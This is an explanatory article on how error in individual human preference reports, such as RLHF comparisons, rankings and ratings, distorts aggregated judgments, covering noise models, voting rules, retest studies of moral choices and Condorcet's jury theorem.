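# How measurement noise in individual preferences distorts aggregated values for AI

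## Where error enters, and how it is modelled

AI developers regularly ask people how AI systems should behave. They show a person two or more possible answers to a request, record which one the person prefers, and combine many of these records into a winning answer, a ranking, or a score for every answer. The most common version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fit a reward model, a program that predicts how much people will like an answer, to a large set of human comparisons, and then train a language model to score well on it.

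Each record measures what somebody values, and like any measurement it contains error. Combining thousands of records into one total reduces some of this error and leaves some unchanged. It also amplifies some, because a few altered records can change the result from one answer to another. Research on these effects draws on psychometrics and survey methodology, which study error in human answers, and on social choice theory, the mathematics of voting.

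A person's *true preference* is what that person would report if measurement had no error. The *report* is the data researchers have, which may be a choice, a ranking, a score, or a prediction of one of these. An *aggregation rule* is any procedure that turns many reports into one result.

### One request, from a person's view to a result

OpenAI gathered reports of this kind for *Collective alignment* (2025), in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a series of requests on which users might reasonably differ. The participants also rated criteria for a good answer, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). One request comes from an imaginary manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership and wants a legal way to avoid hiring them. In the data that Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues released as *CoVal* (2026), the average rating for this request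 is positive both for stating a clear moral objection and for keeping a neutral tone that does not scold.

We can follow the request through with three simplified answers. In *Object*, the AI refuses and calls the plan discrimination. In *Warn*, it sets out the law and the penalties in a neutral tone. In *Persuade*, it challenges the stereotype and describes the business advantages of women in leadership.

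Error can come from the participants themselves. A participant may never have thought about the matter and may rank the answers only because the task requires it. Survey researchers call such responses non-attitudes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies sixty years of this research to AI training. It also discusses preferences that people form on the spot from whatever the question makes salient. Even when a participant has a settled view, fatigue can affect their answers. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* gives the example of doctors, whose prescribing shifts over the day as they tire.

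The wording of a question also adds error. People choose differently when they read of a 90% survival rate than a 10% mortality rate, although the two phrases carry the same information. A subtler problem is that raters can interpret the same criterion differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Their reports then measure different things, even though both may answer carefully and consistently.

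The answer format can also introduce error. People who choose one option over another sometimes give the rejected option the higher number when they rate the two separately. A ranking records only the order of preferences, while a scale from −10 to 10 also records their strength, provided participants remember what the negative numbers mean. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, note that pairwise comparisons tend to favour assertive answers. Ali and colleagues (2026), as summarised in *Hidden Consensus* (2026), found that rating scales and the handling of disagreement can change how the trained model behaves.

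Finally, the reported preference may come from a model of the person. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues) describes a food-donation charity whose donors, recipients, volunteers and employees each made roughly 100 comparisons between possible recipients. Whenever a new donation arrives, a separate model of each stakeholder predicts how that person would rank hundreds of recipients. The models predict about 90% of pairwise comparisons correctly, so the rankings used in the vote contain errors even when the stakeholders' own views are perfectly firm.

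### Random, directional and correlated error

The basic model of error on a score is a sum. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write it as

$$Y_{it} = \mu_i + \epsilon_{it},$$

where $\mu_i$ is person $i$'s true value, $Y_{it}$ is the report on occasion $t$, and $\epsilon_{it}$ is the error. Someone who watched three hours of television a day might report two hours on one occasion and four on another.

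Now suppose 100 people rate the criterion "state a clear moral objection", and that their true ratings average 4.

*Random error* is independent across people and favours no option. If the error in each person's reported rating has a standard deviation of 5 points, the error in the average of 100 reports has a standard deviation of $5/\sqrt{100} = 0.5$ points. With 10,000 reports, it falls to 0.05 points.

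*Directional error* pushes reports towards one option or one end of the scale. If the true average rating is 4 and the wording adds 2 points to everybody's rating, the measured average will be near 6. Surveying 10,000 people will still give an average near 6, and the larger sample will only make the wrong number look more precise.

*Correlated error* is error that many people share. Let the typical miss be 5 points again, but let the errors of any two people have a correlation of 0.2, perhaps because everyone read the same ambiguous sentence. The variance of the average is then

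$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right) = 25\left(0.2 + \frac{0.8}{100}\right) = 5.2,$$

which gives a typical miss of 2.3 points. A hundred people are worth about five independent ones, and no crowd however large brings the miss below 2.2. Within a single survey the shared part looks exactly like directional error. The difference shows only when researchers repeat the survey with new wording or a new prediction model, since a shared error may then point the other way.

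Many statistical models still assume independent errors. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) defines label noise as a mismatch between a rater's report and internal judgment, and observes that errors are often not independent in practice.

Chew and colleagues split the error into a part that comes from the item, a stable part that comes from the person, and a momentary part. This split helps show which errors more data can reduce. Asking the same person ten times removes most of the momentary error but doesn't correct a habit of harsh rating. Asking more people removes the effect of such habits, provided the habits are independent across people and average out to zero. An ambiguous item misleads everyone in the same way, so neither remedy works and somebody has to rewrite the item.

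### Formulas for noisy scores, rankings and comparisons

For scores, $\epsilon$ is usually assumed to follow a normal distribution. If a participant mildly favours a criterion, with a true rating of 2, and the error has a standard deviation of 5 points as before, the reported rating has about a 34% chance of falling below zero, turning a mild "do this" into "avoid this". This is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $-2/5$.

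For rankings the standard choice is the Mallows model. Write $d(\sigma,\sigma^*)$ for the number of pairs of options that a reported ranking $\sigma$ and the true ranking $\sigma^*$ order differently. Then

$$\Pr[\sigma \mid \sigma^*] = \frac{\varphi^{\,d(\sigma,\sigma^*)}}{Z}, \qquad 0 < \varphi < 1,$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add to one. Every further pair in the wrong order multiplies the probability by $\varphi$. With three options and $\varphi = 0.5$, the six possible rankings have weights 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.125, so $Z = 2.625$. The person reports the true ranking with probability $1/2.625$, or 38%, and its exact reverse with probability 5%.

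Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, show how the formula arises from a hypothetical voter who compares every pair of options, gets each comparison right with a fixed probability $p$ above one half, and starts again whenever the answers form a cycle. The resulting rankings follow the Mallows model with $\varphi = (1-p)/p$. In the example $p$ is two thirds, which is also the chance that two neighbouring options end up in the right order. That chance is higher for options further apart, and the top option finishes above the bottom one 76% of the time.

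Caragiannis and colleagues centre every voter's noise on one true ranking, but the formula also allows a different centre for each voter. Kahng and colleagues give each voter a personal central ranking, $\sigma^*_i$. Procaccia and Shah do the same in *Optimal Aggregation of Uncertain Preferences* when they use the Mallows model for people who are unsure of their own tastes. They suggest that researchers ask "how likely is it that you prefer x to y?", and they prove that a rule that ignores such uncertainty can return a worse ranking.

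For single comparisons, the dominant formula in AI training is the Bradley-Terry model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give it as

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}},$$

where $r(y)$ is the utility, or reward, of answer $y$. If *Warn* has a utility one unit above *Object*, people report a preference for *Warn* with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, about 73%. A gap of three units raises this to 95%, and a gap of zero leaves a coin toss. So errors here are commonest between options of nearly equal value, whereas the Mallows model gives every pair of neighbours the same error rate however close they are in quality.

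The 73% figure could mean that every person leans towards *Warn* and reports that leaning 73% of the time, or that 73% of people always choose *Warn* and the other 27% always choose *Object*. A dataset with one comparison per person looks the same in both cases.

### The rules, on one set of ballots

For a choice between two options, *majority rule* picks the one that more than half of the reports favour. With three or more options there are many rules, and they can disagree even when nobody makes a mistake. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, illustrate this with 23 ballots, to which the three answers to the manager fit neatly:

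| Voters | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Object | Warn | Persuade |
| 4 | Object | Persuade | Warn |
| 9 | Warn | Persuade | Object |
| 4 | Persuade | Object | Warn |
| 2 | Persuade | Warn | Object |

*Plurality* counts first places only. *Warn* wins with 9, against 8 for *Object* and 6 for *Persuade*.

The *Borda count* gives an option one point for every option below it on a ballot. *Persuade* wins with 25 points, ahead of *Warn* with 24 and *Object* with 20. Hitzig and colleagues averaged each answer's position across participants to get a crowd ranking, which amounts to the same rule. In an idealised case, RLHF also orders answers by a form of Borda score.

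*Pairwise-majority-consistent rules* rank options by their head-to-head majorities whenever those majorities form a ranking without cycles. On these ballots they form a cycle: *Object* beats *Warn* by 12 to 11, *Warn* beats *Persuade* by 13 to 10, and *Persuade* beats *Object* by 15 to 8. Rules in this family can then give different results. Copeland's rule counts contests won, which produces a three-way tie. The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the ballots, which is *Warn*, *Persuade*, *Object*.

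*Maximal lotteries* pick an option at random, with probabilities set so that no other choice beats the lottery on average in head-to-head votes. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes them for language models, which already produce their answers at random. An option that beats every other gets probability one. In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. The margins of 1, 3 and 7 votes therefore give *Warn* 7/11, *Object* 3/11 and *Persuade* 1/11.

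If one of the four people in the top row misreports and ranks *Warn* above *Object*, the result of the closest contest flips and the cycle disappears.

| Rule | Accurate ballots | One ballot wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality | Warn | Warn |
| Borda count | Persuade | Persuade and Warn tie |
| Copeland | Three-way tie | Warn |
| Kemeny | Warn | Warn |
| Maximal lotteries | Warn 64%, Object 27%, Persuade 9% | Warn 100% |

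The slip changed two Borda scores by one point each, and *Persuade* happened to lead by only one point. In the lottery, the same slip shifted 36 percentage points of probability.

Scores call for other rules. The *mean* averages them, the *median* takes the middle one, and *maximin* picks the answer whose lowest score is highest. Suppose five people rate *Warn* at 8, 7, 6, 5 and −9, and *Persuade* at 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2. *Warn* wins on the mean (3.4 to 3.2) and the median (6 to 3), but loses on maximin (−9 to 2). If the −9 came from someone who misread the scale and meant 9, *Warn* should have won on all three. The mistake lowered *Warn*'s mean by 3.6 points and its median by one, and it changed the maximin winner. With 5,000 raters, the same mistake would move the mean by less than a hundredth of a point but could still change the maximin winner.

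### Three standards of success

A verdict on how well a rule copes with error depends on what the rule was supposed to deliver.

One standard, the *common truth*, assumes that a single correct answer exists and that every report reflects it imperfectly. A rule succeeds if it finds that answer. Caragiannis and colleagues show that, under Mallows noise around a single true ranking, the number of votes that pairwise-majority-consistent rules need to recover the whole ranking grows only logarithmically with the number of options. Plurality needs exponentially many votes, because voters rarely rank the options near the bottom of the true ranking first.

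Kahng and colleagues use a different standard, the *noise-free result*, which is the output that the same rule would give on everyone's true preferences. Voting rules rank differently by this standard. They prove that the Borda count is robust to random error when the true scores are well separated, and that every pairwise-majority-consistent rule fails on some sets of ballots.

The reversal occurs because wide margins are no longer guaranteed once people have their own true rankings. If all voters share one true ranking and each orders any given pair correctly with a probability of at least two thirds, every head-to-head contest has a wide expected margin, and adding voters makes the majority more reliable. When true rankings differ, people's true preferences may split 12 to 11, and a rule that uses only the winner of each contest will change its output if that result flips.

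The noise-free standard compares a rule's result on noisy ballots with the same rule's result on noise-free ballots. A rule that ignored the ballots and always returned *Object* would therefore score perfectly. A high score is worth having only if there is already reason to want the rule.

*Average welfare* measures how well off people are with the result. Suppose 51 people put the value of *Object* at 0.6 and of *Warn* at 0.5, while 49 people put *Object* at 0 and *Warn* at 1. If every report is accurate, majority rule picks *Object*, which gives an average of 0.31, while *Warn* would have given 0.75. The result exactly matches the rule's noise-free result, but it loses more than half of the available welfare because votes do not record how strongly people prefer one option to the other.

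### Noise, or a real difference in values?

The common-truth standard makes sense only if people who disagree are estimating the same thing. Micha (2025) argues in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that standard RLHF relies on this assumption, because fitting one utility function to everyone's comparisons treats disagreement as error around a shared truth. Micha objects that, on questions of alignment, people "can have legitimate differences of opinion rooted in different values or priorities".

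Some disagreements are mistakes, and it is reasonable to treat those as noise. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) lists lapses of attention and unclear guidelines, which better instructions can fix, and reserves the word "signal" for tasks where raters must draw on their own beliefs. Pooling many fallible judgments is also a sound way to answer factual questions. Halpern and colleagues criticize the shared-truth assumption but grant that methods based on it have worked well on tasks where evaluators mostly agree.

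Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide evidence for the other view in *Diverging Preferences*. They examined two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of answers. The annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers read samples of these cases and assigned causes, often several to a case. Factual errors and broken outputs contributed to 14% of the cases from one dataset and 24% from the other. Differences over length contributed to 38% and 44%. Xu and colleagues cite these findings to argue that datasets should keep every annotator's label, and that the variety is valuable whether or not it improves a model's performance.

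The study supports a narrower claim than that. Most of the disagreements it found came from differing tastes in length and layout or from prompts with two sensible readings. Only 4 to 5% of the cases were disputes over whether the AI should comply or refuse. The researchers also inferred the causes from the texts, and did not ask the same people again later to see whether their preferences had changed.

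Ghafouri and colleagues make this point against both camps. They argue that someone who rates the same greeting at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions is neither estimating a shared truth poorly nor expressing a minority value. On their account, some reports have no preference behind them, so a system that preserves those reports isn't preserving a preference. They accept that instability can carry information: an annotator who picks one answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and training on it is defensible. The objection they take most seriously is that a richer noise model, with separate parameters for each annotator and item, could account for all of this. They reply that a missing preference calls for different treatment from a weak one, and that the inconsistency they measured was skewed towards more permissive ratings of harm.

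Part of the dispute can be tested. Chew and colleagues reanalysed a dataset in which four annotators labelled each of 500 items, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and two months later reviewed the labels and the written reasons for them. When the researchers treated the consensus label as the truth, most of the structured variation in error was between items, and ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a wrong label, though that figure is partly circular because they derived the ambiguity flag from the labels themselves. When they instead treated each annotator's own later verdict as the truth, variation between items nearly vanished, almost all of it was between annotators, and ambiguous items had slightly lower odds of error. Annotators had departed from the consensus on those items and later stood by their answers. That looks much more like difference than noise,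 even in a task that researchers once considered objective.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) tries to separate error from real disagreement by using information about annotators' backgrounds to discard erratic labels while keeping systematic differences between groups. On synthetic data, where the right answers are known, its model recovered them better than traditional aggregation did. Repeated questions and group patterns still can't identify a consistent misreading of the criterion. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" passes every consistency test, and if a whole group reads it that way, the result looks just like a difference in values. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they understood the criterion.

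## How consistently people report their values

The simplest way to measure the error in a report is to ask the same person the same question again. If the answer changes but the person's view has not, at least one answer was wrong. Psychologists call the consistency between repeated answers test-retest reliability, and they expect anyone who publishes a questionnaire to report it. Most datasets for training AI record each person's judgment of an item only once, so the evidence about their reliability comes from a handful of studies, several of them very small.

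### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Survey researchers encountered this problem long before AI developers did. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the same people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the earlier answer barely predicted the later one, and Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion for the survey to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues review later research on these non-attitudes, in which people answered anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In that research, offering "I don't know" as an option dramatically changed the distribution of answers.

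In the 1990s the psychologist Paul Slovic developed the idea of *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot, and the political scientist John Zaller proposed an explanation of how this happens with political opinions. He argued that people hold many considerations that point in different directions and answer from whichever ones come to mind, which may differ from day to day.

Repeating the question helps to distinguish people with non-attitudes, who in effect answer at random, from people whose considerations mostly favour one side, who will usually choose that side.

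### Repeating a moral choice

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked online participants which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants could complete up to ten sessions of 60 choices each over two weeks. Six of the choices appeared in every session, once per session in Study One and twice in Study Two. The researchers swapped the patients' sides of the screen and reshuffled the list of their characteristics so that people wouldn't recognise the repeated choices. In Study Two, the characteristics were the years of life the patient would gain, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity. The results come from the 19 of 30 recruits in Study One and the 52 of 82 in Study Two who gave at least 300 answers.

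The researchers defined stability as the share of times a participant chose the patient they picked more often. On the three easy cases in Study Two, where nearly everybody agreed, average stability was between 99.0% and 99.6%. On the three controversial cases, it was between 85.8% and 87.9%. Only five of the 52 participants never changed their answer to any of the six cases.

This measure makes people look steadier than they are. It can't fall below 50%, and someone who tossed a coin all 20 times would score about 59% on average, because one side usually comes up more often by luck. If someone picks the same patient 86% of the time, their answers to two randomly chosen presentations of the case will conflict 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). The group's answers to one of the controversial cases split 53 to 47, and Boerstler and colleagues warn that when people change their answers this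 often, it is hard to be certain of the collective choice.

People are similarly inconsistent on other moral questions. Boerstler and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8 to 20% of participants reversed their judgment on whether to sacrifice some people to save others. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger kidney study, analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, they departed from their usual choice 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the case. Another 823 people passed the attention checks but did not provide three valid sessions. If the people who stayed were more conscientious than those who left, the true rate of switching is higher.

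### Close calls, haste and drift

Carelessness probably explains little of the inconsistency in the kidney data. In Study Two, excluding answers given in under nine seconds did not raise average stability on the repeated cases, which was 93.1% with those answers and 92.1% without them. On the controversial cases, participants took longer when they departed from their usual choice. In one case, they averaged 13.7 seconds for these answers and 9.1 seconds for their usual one. Misclicks can't explain much either, because participants were asked to confirm each choice and went back less than 2% of the time on the repeated cases.

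The number of characteristics on which the patients differed also poorly predicted how stable people's answers were. In one easy case, the patients differed on all five, as they did in the three controversial cases, yet answers were 99% stable.

What did predict switching was how close the two patients came in the participant's own eyes. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to estimate the weight $\beta_{ij}$ that participant $i$ gives to characteristic $j$, and then computed the gap between patients $A$ and $B$:

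$$\text{gap}_i(A,B) = \Bigl|\sum_j \beta_{ij}\,(A_j - B_j)\Bigr|.$$

Across the controversial cases, the rank correlation between this gap and stability was 0.54. The test is slightly circular because the repeated choices were also used to estimate the weights, so a person who splits evenly on a case pulls its estimated gap towards zero. Keswani and colleagues avoided this by estimating the weights from the other choices only, and still found that people switched more when the gap was small.

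Evidence from real people gives some support to the Bradley-Terry assumption that errors are most common between options of nearly equal value. Boerstler and colleagues point out that answers to these close calls are also the most informative about how a person weighs one thing against another, so the errors make that person's values harder to learn. They add that some changed answers may not be errors, because a participant who is indifferent between two patients can choose either without changing their mind.

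Boerstler and colleagues also looked for changes in the weights themselves. They fitted a separate model to each participant's choices in each session, used the models to predict the choice in all 5.76 million possible pairs of patients, and compared the predictions. In Study Two, models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs, only slightly more than the 73% for models of two different people. The real difference is probably larger, because the researchers fitted the models of different people to all of each person's sessions, so those models contain less fitting error.

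Because 60 choices are too few to estimate a model precisely, Boerstler and colleagues repeated the exercise with artificial participants who followed a fixed rule without error. The models of these participants agreed on 89% of pairs from session to session, compared with 80% for real participants. The researchers take this gap as evidence that people change how they decide. The comparison doesn't establish that, because a person with fixed weights who answers close calls inconsistently would also show less agreement than the artificial participants.

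Keswani and colleagues have better evidence of drift. The models fitted to a person's separate sessions agreed less as the time between the sessions grew, which independent random errors would not produce, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). They also found that the steadier half of participants came to rely on fewer characteristics as the sessions went on. Developers should prefer these people's early answers if they were getting tired, and their later answers if they were working out what they cared about. The choices alone can't show which was happening, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well.

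Instability also makes models of people's choices less accurate. Keswani and colleagues trained a model on some of each person's choices and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both their answers and their session models than for people who were stable in both. Some of this error is unavoidable, because no model can correctly predict both answers when someone answers the same question in two ways.

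### Judgments of AI answers

The participants who chose which patient should get a kidney were all laypeople judging imaginary cases, and that task differs from choosing between two paragraphs. Fewer studies have retested the judgments that reward models learn from, and those studies are smaller.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studies whether people like AI answers that draw on personal information about them. In a retest, ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 pairs of answers again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs, or 68%. They did so in 74% of the 46 pairs where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% of the 29 pairs where they had called it "slightly better". This fits the pattern that people judge close calls less consistently, but with so few pairs, a difference of this size could easily be luck.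 Participants could also say that the answers were about the same, and switching to that option counted as disagreement, so the remaining 32% is not a rate of outright reversals.

People can give inconsistent answers within a single sitting when the answer format changes. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked with four AI models side by side, then both ranked and rated the conversations. The highest-rated model was also ranked first 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

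The same participants had written a short statement two years earlier about how they wanted AI to behave. When the researchers showed them their statements, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. This suggests far more consistency than any of the figures for individual judgments, but the test was much easier because participants could see what they had written, and a general statement about good behaviour is easier to endorse than a particular answer. Almost half of the participants edited the text when given the chance, mostly in small ways.

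Two other studies found moderate to high consistency on narrower tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators saw some pairs of AI answers a second time in reverse order, and their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average on a five-point scale. They were rating qualities such as form and meaning, on which people may well be more consistent than on values. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator scored a set of images again after six months. The two sets of scores had a weighted kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers attribute the changes to the annotator becoming more critical over time. If that is right, the scores shifted in one direction, and the later ones may be better.

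### Inconsistency in two existing datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two published datasets for cases in which one person had rated similar material more than once, instead of running a new retest. In the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people chatted with AI models and rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software converted to a score from 1 to 100. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests from 0 to 100.

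Ghafouri and colleagues counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the same person scored similar prompts at least 15 points apart. They measured similarity with a program that compares the meanings of sentences. By this definition, 20% of the candidate pairs in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

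Neither overall rate reliably measures how often people contradict themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 involved the same AI reply. PRISM participants saw up to four different replies to an opening prompt, and they had good reason to score a good reply and a bad one differently. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are counted. A robustness check in the paper's appendix uses the same similarity threshold but covers 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and it gives a rate of 55%.

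PluriHarms had seven candidate pairs of requests, and the researchers judged one request more harmful than the other in four of them. Under the coding rules in the appendix, 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" answers came from people who rated the more harmful request more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought they should.

The other three pairs make a better test, because the researchers judged that both versions asked for the same thing.

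| Subject of the two requests | Mean harm rating, first wording | Mean harm rating, second wording | Moved more than 15 points | Moved more than 30 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 11% | 5% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses | 48.2 | 49.3 | 37% | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 42% | 24% |

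On the app question, over a third of the annotators changed their ratings by a lot, but the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out, so the mean barely changed. The reactor question shows something closer to directional error, since the first wording drew ratings 15 points higher on average. One annotator rated the first wording 100 and the second 0. Comparing the two wordings is a fair test only if the requests are equivalent, and a single researcher made that judgment. The first asks how to "rapidly increase reactivity" and the second how to "maximize reactor power output", which a reasonable person might find less alarming.

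The app figures also don't fit the usual assumption that errors in scores follow a normal distribution. In the app, 37% of people changed their rating by more than 15 points. If the errors were normally distributed, only about 7% would have changed it by more than 30, but three times as many did. Most annotators stayed close to their first rating, while a large minority gave a very different one.

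To find out why such changes occur, Ghafouri and colleagues read 44 cases from PRISM in which one person had given scores at least 15 points apart to the same prompt and reply from the same model. They attributed 25 cases to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, four to measurement artefacts, in which the annotator seemed confused or inattentive, and one to a genuine view that had not yet settled. In one case of a constructed preference, a person gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which can seem either balanced or evasive. One artefact was a score of 91 for a reply that merely repeated the user's words, which the same person elsewhere scored at 50.

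These 44 cases can't show how common each type is among ratings in general, because the researchers chose them for being inconsistent. Some may also come from a single occasion, because after the opening turn PRISM showed participants two replies from the same model together, and two short replies to "Hello" can easily be identical.

The sorting is also partly circular. The researchers looked for non-attitudes by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so all 18 cases of greetings and similar small talk fell into that group, and none of the four value-laden cases did. The sample therefore provides a good deal of evidence about how people rate pleasantries, but little evidence that people often have no preference on contested moral questions.

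### Removing the less consistent annotators

The most striking result in the paper concerns what happens to a group's verdict when inconsistent people leave it. For this Ghafouri and colleagues used a new measure, the inconsistency ratio, on the PluriHarms data. For annotator $a$ and a theme $t$, such as privacy or self-harm, it is

$$\text{ratio}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{expected variance for as many of } a\text{'s ratings drawn at random}}.$$

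Annotators with a higher average ratio tended to give lower harm ratings, with a correlation of −0.65. The half with lower ratios rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the half with higher ratios. Ghafouri and colleagues cite this skew towards permissive ratings as a reason not to treat inconsistency as ordinary noise.

This ratio compares a person's answers to different requests on one theme, not repeated answers to the same request, and Li and colleagues deliberately chose requests that ranged from harmless to dangerous. Suppose a theme contains four borderline requests and one appalling one. A strict person might rate all five at about 90, while a lenient person might rate the borderline ones at 20 and the appalling one at 90. Both could give the same ratings a week later, but the lenient person's ratings vary far more within the theme, which raises their ratio. Some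 of the correlation may therefore reflect stable differences in strictness.

The paper's headline result is that filtering out the high-inconsistency annotators flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. The simulation behind it repeatedly drew five annotators and called a request harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. These counts add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the headline figure seems to combine the effect of removing inconsistent people with the effect of removing consistent ones. The 13.2 points need a similar correction, because they are the gap between the two halves, and dropping one half moves the overall mean by only about half as much.

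The researchers also don't compare these flips with the number they would get by removing half of the annotators at random. If the share of annotators who call a request harmful were spread evenly between 0 and 100% across the 150 prompts, a random half of the 100 annotators would reverse the majority on about six prompts. The real number would probably be higher because PluriHarms contains an unusually large number of borderline requests, and panels of five add further chance variation. Seventeen is still well above six, and removing the more lenient half probably had some effect, but removing lenient people for any reason would have much the same result.

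The analysis doesn't show whether the new labels are better, since there is no independent standard of harm to check them against. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Li and colleagues, who collected the ratings, treat differences between annotators as information about their values. They found, for example, that people with more experience of toxic behaviour online gave higher harm ratings. A filter that favours strict annotators could therefore discard a legitimate view along with the noise. However, Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation in the ratio, so the filter would not mainly affect one recognisable group.

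They argue that carelessness doesn't explain the inconsistencies, which persist among annotators who pass attention checks and vary with wording and content. Response times in the kidney studies support this, at least for moral choices. They also argue that averaging many ratings may not remove errors that depend on wording or content. That is true of directional errors, but they don't show how much of the error in ordinary training data is directional. They calculate that repeating 5% of 10,000 judgments would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. They concede that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in the datasets that companies use, or how much they affect the finished models.

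### Misreadings that repeat themselves

Even a well-designed retest measures only the momentary part of the error. A person's fixed error, $b_i$, cancels when researchers subtract one answer from the other:

$$Y_{i1} - Y_{i2} = (\mu_i + b_i + \epsilon_{i1}) - (\mu_i + b_i + \epsilon_{i2}) = \epsilon_{i1} - \epsilon_{i2}.$$

Someone whose $b_i$ is 40 points can therefore look perfectly reliable. Wording that pushes everyone's answers in one direction won't make them look unreliable either, provided the wording stays the same. People who remember their first answer and repeat it will also look more reliable than they are, which is why the kidney researchers carefully disguised the repeated cases.

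In the *PRISM-X* experiment, for example, every additional 100 characters in a first reply multiplied by 1.57 the odds that a participant would choose it. A person who always picks the longer reply would appear consistent on any retest, but it would still be unclear whether they want more detail or merely take length as a sign of quality.

The hardest case is a question that people understand in different ways. Psychometricians say that a question has *measurement invariance* if people with the same true value tend to give the same answer whichever group they belong to. They test for it by matching people from two groups on their answers to the rest of a questionnaire and checking whether the groups still answer this question differently. The test works only if the other questions don't share the ambiguity and the researchers know which groups to compare. People who interpret a word the same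 way may have nothing else in common, which makes those groups hard to identify.

The word "harmful" can produce this kind of split. In one PluriHarms request, the writer asks which household items people misuse for self-injury and says they want to understand the risks in order to avoid them. An annotator who thinks about the writer's intentions might rate it low, while one who thinks about what the answer would make possible might rate it high. Each would give the same rating again next week, and the two might agree completely about what an AI should do. In a small survey of their own, Ghafouri and colleagues asked instead whether an accurate and helpful response would be harmful in the real world, which at least makes clear that people should judge the response's effects rather than the writer's intentions.

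## Jury theorems and voting as estimation of a common truth

In the controversial kidney cases, people departed from their usual choice about one time in seven, but asking many people might still produce a reliable answer. The oldest mathematical argument for this comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher who published his work on voting in 1785. He used the common-truth standard, under which one option is correct and each vote is an imperfect attempt to identify it.

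### Condorcet's theorem

Suppose an odd number $n$ of people choose between two options. Each person picks the correct one with the same probability $p$, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability

$$P(n,p)=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that voters choose independently between two options, one of which is correct, and that each voter chooses correctly with probability $p$. If $p$ is above one half, the probability that the majority is correct rises as voters join and approaches certainty. If $p$ is below one half, it falls towards zero.

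| Voters | Majority right if $p = 0.6$ | Majority right if $p = 0.49$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60.0% | 49.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 48.5% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 47.3% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 42.0% |
| 1,001 | over 99.99% | 26.3% |
| 10,001 | over 99.99% | 2.3% |

The law of large numbers explains the limit. As the number of voters $n$ grows, the share of correct votes settles near $p$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For 101 voters with $p = 0.6$, the standard deviation is 4.9 percentage points, so the majority is wrong only if the share falls about two standard deviations below its expected value. For 1,001 voters, the share would have to fall more than six standard deviations below.

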